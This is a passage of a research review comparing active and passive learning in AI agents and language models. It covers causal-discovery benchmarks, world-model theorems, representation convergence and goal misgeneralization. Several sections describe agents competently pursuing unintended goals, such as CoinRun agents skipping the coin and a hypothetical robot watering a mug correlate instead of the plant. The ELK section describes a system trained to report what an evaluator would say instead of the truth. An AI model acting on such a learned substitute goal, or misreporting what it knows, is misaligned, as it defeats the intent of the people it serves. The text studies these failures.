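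When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. With results from experiments that let the other variables change, it did so in 9. In systems with linear effects, across all the models, 94% of the errors the researchers could attribute came from how the models designed their experiments rather than from their reasoning about the results. Most models rarely ran a controlled experiment without being told to. There were strong exceptions, including GPT-6 Astra, which found exactly the right causes in all 15 systems of a shared test.

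Adding a five-step procedure to the prompt led three of the weaker models to run an average of 2.7 to 4.5 controlled experiments per system, up from none. They then found the exact causes in 40% to 87% of systems. So these models could already run a controlled experiment, and what they lacked was mostly the habit of doing so. The models also neglected what they could have learned from observation alone. Every variable was visible, so back-door adjustment was possible. In 80% of the linear cases where a model had saved observations, it had enough data to identify the causes this way but didn't do the calculation.

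Even the best models struggle when there are many possible causes to search. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 experiments to repair a simulated production system with about 25 controls. The system's causal links were random, so models could not rely on knowledge of real greenhouses or data centers. GPT-6 Astra recommended a working repair in 53% of systems, and in 43% it also explained the fault correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol did both in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. A simple program repaired 51% by ranking the controls on their correlation with the output and then testing them.

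GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always tested a control that mattered, but often missed the right dose or a second control that the repair also needed. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults. Part of the difficulty was keeping track of earlier results, because the models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of correct repairs with correct explanations rose from 41% to 56%.

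In an earlier test, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026, *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*) found that a standard statistical method recovered causal links better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and that GPT-5.4 did no better than randomly drawn links. They describe these results as a check on the benchmark, which they are still adjusting.

None of these studies can show where the models' abilities came from, because the leading models had both passive pretraining and reinforcement learning, and the tests measure the combined result. A direct comparison would take models with the same pretraining, let some practice running experiments, and train the others on recordings of that practice.

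### What training needs and what deployment needs

The training recordings must include interventions, but the learner doesn't have to make them. The recordings also need to cover many different patterns of causal links for the agent to handle new ones well. Lampinen and colleagues first used 1,277 patterns. When they cut the number to 428, the agent did less well on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly.

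The case for letting a model act during training is stronger when the demonstrators knew things that the recordings leave out. Counterfactual teaching counts as active learning by our definition, because the model's choices determine which situations it is trained on. Acting during training also helps an agent whose mistakes never appear in its data, like the passive Atari agents, but for a different reason.

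Deployment raises a separate problem, because no recording covers the particular system in front of the agent. Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from the five-variable task, in both training and testing. Agents that went straight to the goal did much worse, even on familiar patterns of causal links. Agents that could first watch the undisturbed system did somewhat better, but far worse than agents that could intervene. A model that has read about thousands of levers and lamps may guess well about a new pair, but if a hidden timer might be involved, it needs the result of an intervention on that pair.

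Someone else could run that experiment too. The agent with five variables had learned to test each variable once, regardless of earlier results, so a log of another agent's tests on the same system would probably have been just as useful. Choosing the tests matters more in tasks like the repair problem, where 15 experiments can't cover every dose and combination of 25 controls and the best next test depends on the last result.

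## Whether active and passive learners end up with the same concepts

A learner that is good at enough tasks may have little freedom in how it models the world. If so, active and passive learners that are equally competent in the same world should end up with much the same knowledge. Several theorems support this idea by showing what a competent agent must know. Evidence from comparing the representations of separately trained networks is more mixed.

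### What a competent agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, stays fixed. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the table and then pressing a button, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability q, this agent need only achieve it with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is its failure rate.

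The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 30% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve either by turning left and then having the lamp light at most twice in ten presses, or by turning right and then having it light at least three times. The chance of at most two lights is 38%, so an agent that makes no mistakes turns right. If the researcher raises the limit so that turning left allows three lights, the chance is 65%, and the agent turns left. From this switch in the agent's first move, the researcher can infer, without looking inside the agent, that the lamp lights about three times in ten.

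Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an agent that achieves goals of depth 51 as often as possible (δ = 0), and a true probability of 0.5, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the bound rises to 0.14. The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen.

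The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained. Richens and colleagues tested it on passive learners, which were trained on recordings of a random policy in a world with 20 states and five actions. The researchers recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The exception is an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, which they proved can be optimal without its behavior revealing anything about the probabilities.

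*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see the full state. The extended theorem requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin to choose its first move and do well enough at every bet without knowing anything.

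The extended result holds even if all states look the same to the agent. There is no deadline, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until the relevant events have happened. It only has to know which way of achieving the goal is more likely to work. The goals describe real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals described observations instead, even an optimal agent might not know the underlying world. This exception could matter for an agent whose reward depends on what its camera shows.

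In an earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) showed that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can keep making good decisions after interventions on any variable in its environment. The model only has to include the variables that affect the agent's score. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so judging their risks correctly requires knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. The proof covers decisions that don't change the environment, such as diagnoses, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

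This theorem shows what a passive learner must know if it can cope with every such change, but it doesn't show that a passive learner can become that robust. If a set of recordings leaves open whether the lever lights the lamp, no training method can reliably turn those recordings into an agent that copes with every such change.

### Who chose the states?

The 2025 theorem takes the set of states as given, so it doesn't show which distinctions a learner will draw. Suppose the states record only whether a mug is on the table, on the shelf or in the sink. A robot that can achieve every goal about the mug's location must know how its actions move the mug. The theorem would apply to this robot even if it couldn't represent whether the mug is clean. A second robot could be just as competent and have the same knowledge of where mugs go, but have different concepts because it also distinguishes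 clean mugs from dirty ones.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method recovers the environment's real transition probabilities, not the model the agent itself uses to choose its actions.

The theorem also requires competence only relative to what is achievable. If no agent could achieve a goal, the required success rate is (1 − δ) × 0 = 0, so the agent doesn't need to know anything about that goal. But achievable goals can involve features the agent can't control. For example, an agent can't influence a lamp that flickers at random, but it can bet on how often the lamp will light, and it must know how the lamp behaves to win as often as possible. The theorem assumes that the agent is good at such bets. Few robots practice them, so we can infer little from the theorem about what a real robot knows of things it can't control.

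The theorem doesn't cover features that never change. For example, if one kitchen has green walls and another has white ones, and the robot can't paint, no sequence of actions leads from the first kitchen to the second.

### Do different networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge toward the same representation of reality as the networks and their data grow. One reason is that each extra task rules out some of the representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks. Others are that larger networks should be better at finding the best representation and that networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

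They prove a version of this for an idealized world. Certain networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. With enough data, the similarity between the codes for events a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log₂ [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If a mug and a kettle each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 5%, their similarity is log₂(0.05 / (0.1 × 0.1)), or about 2.3 bits. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures and text, so a vision network and a language network will learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

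Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on real networks using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model's representation and the ten captions nearest to its caption in a language model's representation, then measured what fraction matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

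Later tests suggest that the agreement is real but coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the original test used only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's ten nearest neighbors were the closest 1% of the collection and often not very similar to it. When they repeated the test with up to 15 million pictures, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop. With more pictures to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

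Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this gap. When Koepke and colleagues gave the language models captions of up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They also found that the trend toward closer agreement with vision did not continue in recent language models when the models were judged by their scores on reasoning tests.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem, which is that some measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their codes are unrelated. Longer codes and more layers provide more chances for accidental matches. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with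 vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor measure. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are neighbors but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of 1,024 is still a coarse measure, and their larger test supports their objection.

Coarse agreement can still be useful. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched the codes of separately trained vision and language models without any examples of pictures paired with their captions. On average, about 15% of the captions ended up closer to a picture than its own caption did, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs. The unpaired method also sorted pictures into ten categories with 47% accuracy,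 so the two kinds of model evidently share some broad categories.

These studies don't test whether control matters, because their vision and language models were passive learners. Two passive learners can agree because the people who took the pictures and wrote the captions had the same interests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also questions whether similarity scores can settle what a representation is about. It suggests looking at how a system uses its representation in tasks, which our working definition of a concept also requires.

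### Comparing words with actions

The closest test with actions also lacks an active learner. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. The agent's representations of the instructions started with no information about what the words meant and developed only as it learned which actions to take. Milano and Nolfi compared these representations with those of language models on the same 108 instructions. On average, 68% to 70% of an instruction's 15 nearest neighbors in the agent's representations were also among its nearest neighbors in those of three language models, compared with 13% for random representations. The overlap among the language models themselves was 83% to 93%.

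Milano and Nolfi's agent learned by copying 10,000 recorded episodes of a program that could already do the tasks, so it didn't choose its training data, although they present the study as a comparison between passive observation and embodied interaction. The agent's success shows that learning what to do can produce an internal representation somewhat like one learned from text.

Even that similarity may be very coarse. The instructions combined six opening phrases with 18 objects. If two codes grouped the instructions by opening phrase but shared nothing else, each instruction would have 17 neighbors with the same phrase, and the codes would share on average 15/17, or 88%, of their 15 nearest neighbors. They would share 5/17, or 29%, of the five nearest and 6% of the single nearest. The measured figures for the language models were lower, at 68% to 70%, about 25%, and 4% to 5%. Grouping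 by phrase would therefore be more than enough to produce the measured overlap, though Milano and Nolfi did not test whether it did.

*Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons* (2025) reports that a model trained to recognize actions and a separate model trained to carry them out also developed similar codes. But *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) warns that robots' codes for actions need not fit language well. Training usually rewards a robot for reproducing physical movements accurately, but people give the same name to many different movements, and sometimes give different names to movements that differ by only a centimeter, such as touching a cup and pushing it. A physically accurate code may therefore divide actions differently than words do.

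Testing whether control changes the result would require comparing an agent that chose its own episodes with one trained on recordings of those episodes, using larger sets of instructions. The maze experiment with recorded mouse paths came closer to this comparison than any of the convergence studies, and its passive models developed orderly codes when the paths covered the maze well.

### Concepts without the experience

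If acting and sensing shape concepts, a model trained only on text should differ from people most on words about the senses and the body. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking language models to rate thousands of words on the same scales as human volunteers. The scales covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use each part of the body with it. The models matched people best on the general qualities, less well on the senses and worst on use of the body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard the study as a way to separate what language contributes to concepts from what sensory and motor experience contributes.

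The pattern fits the idea that acting matters, but it has other explanations. Models that had also learned from images matched people better on visual qualities, even though they received the images passively, so recordings of movement could likewise shrink the gap for movement. Rating how much a person uses the foot when thinking about a word is an unusual task, and a model may do badly at it even though it has learned what feet do. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which training on some of the human ratings considerably improved models' ratings of other words. That training supplied no bodily experience, so the models either already contained some of the knowledge or could infer it from a few examples.

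People born blind show how much someone can learn about color from other people's words. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the colors of objects. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a color than two cars are. The two groups also gave similar reasons and made similar predictions about imaginary objects. Blind people had apparently learned more from language about how color works than about the colors of particular objects.

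Text can also convey some of the similarities between colors. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models represent color words much as people perceive the colors, with similar colors close together. This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire the structure of a sensory concept without the sense. It is not evidence about learners who have no control over what they observe, because a learner can lack a sense and still have that control. Blind people, for example, explore the world with their hands and ask questions about it.

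Knowing the structure of a concept doesn't immediately let someone apply it through a new sense. Richard Held, who had studied the kittens, also studied children who were born blind and gained sight through surgery. At first they could not match a shape they saw to one they had felt, but they quickly learned to. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed some action data to connect what it had learned from video to motor commands.

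### When a goal doesn't fit the world model

Differences between concepts become a practical problem when someone gives an agent a goal, because the goal may rely on things or distinctions that the agent's model of the world doesn't contain. The things and distinctions in a model are its ontology, so this problem is called an ontology mismatch. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) describes one way this can happen, in which an agent has a goal stated in terms of its current model and then replaces that model with a better one. If the goal was to collect as many solid objects as possible, and the new model contains only atoms and forces, the agent has to work out what the goal now means.

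De Blanc proposed matching the states of the old model with states of the new one that behave similarly, and transferring the goal through this match. The method can help when the new model is more detailed, but it can't recover a distinction that the new model has lost. If the old model had separate states for clean and dirty mugs and the new one has a single state for both, any match must give that state one value.

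Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the opposite problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. The system may have information that a thief has replaced the diamond, even though the picture looks normal. People would like to train it to report that information. But in every case people can check, an honest answer matches the answer a person would give after watching the video, so training may teach the system to answer honestly or to answer as that person would. The problem is harder if the system's model has no simple equivalent of "the diamond is in the vault" and describes the situation in terms people don't use.

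In the second problem, the system has the necessary knowledge, but people have trouble asking for it. An agent that learned only about what it could control might have the first problem, because it may lack the necessary distinction.

### A goal about something the agent could not control

Suppose a robot trains in a kitchen with a potted plant on the windowsill. The plant is sometimes healthy and sometimes wilted, whatever the robot does, and its condition doesn't affect the robot's work. Later, someone gives the robot a watering can and asks it to keep the plant healthy. The worry is that the robot has no concept for this goal to refer to. The argument has five steps:

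1. During training, the robot couldn't affect the plant, and the plant couldn't affect the robot.
2. Its training method removed features of this kind from its representation.
3. A healthy plant and a wilted one therefore get the same code.
4. Anything that the robot computes from the code alone, including how well a situation meets a goal, comes out the same for both plants.
5. The robot therefore can't prefer a healthy plant to a wilted one.

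The first step describes the example, and the third and fourth follow logically from the second. More examples of healthy and wilted plants won't help unless the code changes.

The second step depends on evidence from small worlds, such as the random dot that the networks dropped and the triangle whose orientation blurred. The empowerment agents' codes still varied slightly with noise, and further training might amplify even a small trace. Unlike the dot, a plant wilts slowly and predictably, and a code can easily include predictable things.

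The fifth step follows only if nothing else in the code is related to the plant's health. Suppose the person who waters the plant during training also tends to leave a mug on the shelf, and the plant is healthy on 80% of the days when the mug is there and on 20% of the other days. If the robot's code includes the mug but not the plant, a robot that learns the goal from examples will assign a value of 0.8 to having the mug on the shelf and 0.2 to having it elsewhere. It will then put the mug on the shelf and leave the plant dry, because it has learned to value the closest correlate of the plant's health that it could represent. The result would look like a goal that generalized wrongly, which can also happen when an agent has all the concepts it needs.

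This conclusion is an inference, because Ivashkov et al. and Bastankhah et al. measured what their codes left out but did not then give an agent a goal about the missing feature.

Broad pretraining is the main reason to doubt that the problem would arise in current robots. Many of them start with an encoder or a language model trained on huge amounts of video or text, which include many examples of wilted plants. Zhu describes passive recordings and records of a robot's own actions as complementary sources of knowledge, and a system that uses both doesn't have to learn every distinction from its own experience of control. If the pretrained encoder stays frozen, practice in the kitchen can't remove information about the plant from its output. If practice also changes the encoder, that information could fade, depending on what the training rewards.

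A robot with more possible actions would also have fewer blind spots. If it had used the watering can during training, the plant would have been control-relevant from the start. The weather and the moods of the people it works for would also be control-relevant if they affected what it could do. But people care about some things that an agent may never influence in training, such as whether a patient is in pain during a procedure that the agent only schedules. The designers would have to foresee these things to include them.

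The training loss may matter more than whether the robot is active. A model trained to reconstruct the whole image from its encoding must keep information about the plant if the plant fills enough of the image. A model trained to predict future frames will tend to keep whatever helps it predict them, whoever controls the robot. A model will discard the plant only if its loss favors information about the agent's own actions or influence, and Ivashkov and colleagues used such a loss to train a passive learner. An active robot that learns to reconstruct what it sees could therefore have a concept of a wilted plant, while a passive one trained to infer actions from the same recordings might not.

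## Whether choosing observations changes which goal is learned

A robot that can tell a healthy plant from a wilted one may still competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations, even if its training reward was correct. Researchers have repeatedly produced this failure, called goal misgeneralization, in agents that learn from their own actions, so control over observations does not prevent it. Control could make it more or less likely, depending on whether the agent's choices lead it to situations that distinguish the intended goal from others that fit its past rewards equally well.

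### Right skills, wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes failures of goal from failures of capability. One agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skillfully around obstacles and followed the bot, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. This is a failure of goal, and a faulty training reward did not cause it, because the agent had been rewarded only for the correct order.

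"Goal" describes behavior here. Shah and colleagues require that the agent can do the intended task in the new situation, but that its behavior is consistent with some other goal. They don't require that the agent desires the goal or represents it internally.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

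The agent still picked up many coins that lay in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents skipped the coin, and doing it in more levels reduced skipping further.

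Even "reach the end" only approximately describes what the original agent learned. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, but the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

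The CoinRun agent was an active learner, but its control did not help because none of its actions could move the coin. A passive learner trained on recordings of the same levels would have faced the same ambiguity.

### A thousand episodes against one

Suppose a learner is considering two hypotheses, that touching the coin earns the reward and that reaching the end does. Each new episode changes the odds between them:

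new odds = old odds × P(outcome | coin earns it) / P(outcome | end earns it)

Suppose each hypothesis predicts outcomes correctly 99% of the time. In an ordinary training level, the agent reaches the end, touches the coin and gets 10 points. Both hypotheses gave that outcome a probability of 0.99, so a thousand such episodes multiply the odds between them by (0.99 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1. If the learner began by favoring the end over the coin 9 to 1, perhaps because reaching the end is a simpler rule, the odds are still 9 to 1.

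Then the agent touches a coin halfway through a level and immediately gets 10 points. This result had a probability of 0.99 under the coin hypothesis and 0.01 under the end hypothesis, so the odds shift by a factor of 99, from 9 to 1 in favor of the end to 11 to 1 in favor of the coin. The agent would learn just as much by reaching the end of a level without the coin and getting no points.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, a training process that guarantees only optimal behavior in training may produce a capable agent with the wrong goal. The proof doesn't establish how often this will happen. That depends on what is easiest for the network to learn, which is hard to predict. In one maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then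 offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than color.

Neural networks also don't update their odds as this calculation does, so one separating episode is rarely enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. If scores on each level range from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training levels separate the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Training that only gets within 0.01 of the best score can therefore end with that policy. In two of the paper's three grid worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about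 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough.

### When the agent doesn't represent the coin

The calculation assumes that the learner has both hypotheses. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that the CoinRun agent doesn't. In the experiment, a trained agent handed control to an expert whenever it was uncertain which action to take. This helped, but less than asking for help at random moments. The agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin.

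The researchers then trained separate policies to decide when to call the expert. A policy given the raw picture called 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy given only the agent's internal representation called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, apparently because it was responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin at all. If they are right, the CoinRun failure is partly an ontology mismatch. This indirect evidence suggests that active learning about goals is limited, because an agent can't ask about a distinction it doesn't represent. The agent also received help only after training, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking questions would change the goal an agent learns.

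### Seeking information and seeking reward

Suppose a CoinRun agent could choose, at the start of each episode, between an easy level with the coin at the end and a harder level with the coin halfway along.

An agent that seeks information about the reward should choose the hard level. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, touching the halfway coin and seeing whether it gives reward yields about 0.92 bits of information, while finishing the easy level yields none. But an agent curious only about how the level works could learn where every monster goes and still not know what earns points.

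An agent that seeks only reward may never learn which hypothesis is correct. Once the easy level has given it reward, the agent has no reason to try another level, and all its later episodes fit both hypotheses. If someone else had assigned the levels at random, half of its episodes would have distinguished the two hypotheses. In this example, choosing its own observations makes the agent more likely to keep the wrong goal.

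The result changes if pursuing the wrong goal leads the agent into a situation where the right and wrong goals call for different actions. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably both required it to chop more. As it improved, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. An active learner can thus correct a wrong goal by experiencing the loss of reward it causes, much as an Atari agent corrects an overestimate by acting on it. But when the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and learning restraint afterward could not bring them back.

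Both kinds of agent need an environment varied enough to include situations that distinguish between the possible goals, and a correct reward in those situations. The agent that seeks information also needs to represent the alternative goals, while the agent that seeks reward needs something that moves it away from behavior that already works, such as random exploration or a change in its surroundings.

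### Habits that narrow the evidence

An agent's habits can create a misleading pattern that the environment doesn't contain. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their agents saw a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and had to reach the goal of the same color at the far end. An agent that always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple can forget the signal, because its location reveals which one it saw. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other, the agents could no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

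The agent's settled policy created the correlation between its location and the signal. An agent that moved at random would have had to remember the signal, because its location would have revealed nothing. When the agent slides onto the wrong path and heads for the wrong color, this may be a failure of memory more than of goals, since it may have lost the information it needed. A passive learner trained on recordings of the settled agent could also learn to rely on location instead of memory, but one trained on the earlier, more varied attempts would be less likely to.

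The learning rule also affects how strong such habits become. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the average for situations that the agent represents as the same. The formula multiplies the effect of each combination of situation and action by one minus its share of such a group, so a combination that makes up 99% of the group gets a factor of 0.01, and one that makes up 1% gets 0.99. Rare events therefore count for more when they occur, and in three simple environments agents trained with the advantage coped better with unfamiliar paths. Using the advantage is probably not a full solution, because the agents that failed on the ice had trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that normally uses it already.

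Brown and Young provide more direct evidence about goals. They trained 108 agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, and most were then trained on a different target. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents still favored features of their first target after training on the second. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued the second target's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

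So goals learned early can persist and hold back later ones. But the experimenters, not the agents, set the order of the tasks. The claim that agents entrench their own early goals by choosing what to experience is still an inference from this result and the one from the icy maze.

Forcing an agent to explore can counteract habits learned from a narrow range of situations. In *Explore-Go* (2024), an agent explores for a while at the start of every episode and then trains only on what happens afterward. In a small test world, ordinary PPO agents did not consistently handle a new background color, and agents that explored first did significantly better. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) explains the method as a way to widen the range of starting states. If that is the whole explanation, an engineer could get the same benefit by varying the agent's starting states,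 without giving it any more control. The tests measured task performance, not which goal the agents had learned, and exploring inside a CoinRun level would not have changed the coin's position.

### Choosing levels where the agent falls short

The training program can also choose situations that distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor levels with high regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Suppose a mouse has learned to run to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is. When the cheese is in the corner, the mouse gets the best achievable score of 1, so its regret is 0. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse may score 0, which makes its regret 1. A program that picks high-regret levels will keep placing the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

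The researchers prove that this works in an ideal case. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within a small margin of the lowest possible value, the agent's score on any mix of levels will be within that same margin of the best score. The proof assumes the same two conditions as before, that the separating levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them.

In the maze with the cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% separating levels, but all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The most advanced version used the best possible score for every level and worked in all three grid worlds with as few as one separating level in 100,000. With no separating levels at the start, the method could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels.

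The main weakness of regret-based methods is that regret is hard to estimate. In one environment, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. When levels had many keys and few chests, agents rarely got a high score by chance, so estimates of the best possible score based on past attempts were too low. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training.

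In these experiments, an outside program chooses the agent's levels based on the agent's current failures. A learner can therefore get the correction that active learning sometimes provides without choosing its own observations. The study didn't include a yoked agent, which would train on levels picked for another agent's failures, so we can't tell how closely the selection has to match the learner.

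### The brake light

Imitation learners have a related problem, because several rules can explain the same demonstrations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a human driver's view of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is already on for most of the time the driver is braking, so the network can predict the driver well by braking when it sees the light. When the network itself drives, it never starts to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until it brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better, although it has less information.

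The car example is a thought experiment, but the researchers produced the same effect in a simulated car on a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. The networks still predicted recorded behavior almost perfectly, but when they acted, they earned less reward than networks without that input, or needed many more demonstrations to match them.

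To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act under every hypothesis about which inputs matter. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, there are 2² = 4 hypotheses. The network then acted on different hypotheses and shifted toward those that earned more reward. One drive that ignores the light and one that ignores the pedestrian would nearly be enough to identify the correct hypothesis. In the hill and hopping tasks, this process took tens of episodes. The method could also query an expert about what to do in situations where the hypotheses disagreed most. A small number of queries helped in the same two tasks but not in the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

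A car that never starts to brake has failed in capability, so this is not strictly goal misgeneralization. But the solution is the same as for the coin. The learner needs cases in which the competing explanations predict different things, though it doesn't have to produce them itself. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot learned from demonstrations to take a book from a shelf. Demonstrations of pulling the book straight out had a white background more often than the others, so the robot often pulled straight out when it saw a white background, even if another book was stacked on top. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data, without giving the robot any control over what it learned from.

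### Robots that imitate and robots that practice

Comparisons of imitation and reinforcement learning in robots show a clear benefit from practice, but they mostly test skill rather than which goal the robot learned. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) took a model that turns a camera image and an instruction into arm movements and trained it to pick up and place objects in simulation. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations, the point at which adding more stopped helping. Another practiced using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The two did about equally well under training conditions, but the PPO version did 42.6% better with unseen objects and tables.

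The model that practiced learned to recover from failed grasps and to follow an object that moved partway through the task. The imitating model sometimes kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. Practice gave no clear advantage when only the visual conditions changed, such as when the researchers added unfamiliar textures. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice covering a wider range of positions and movements. Both models were told what to pick up, and the tests did not put the intended goal in conflict with a plausible substitute.

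In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, Song (2025) similarly found that PPO agents beat imitators at visual navigation in unfamiliar places. With more demonstrations of optimal routes, the imitators matched the PPO agents on a score that reflects both arrival and how direct the route is, but they still arrived less often. However, *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online training requires far more resources than imitation.

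These comparisons change the data, the objective and the amount of control at once. Training a third robot on recordings of the practicing robot's attempts, including their rewards, would help separate the effect of control from the effects of the other two. The tests would still need cases like the misplaced coin to reveal anything about goals.

### An experiment on gaze and goals

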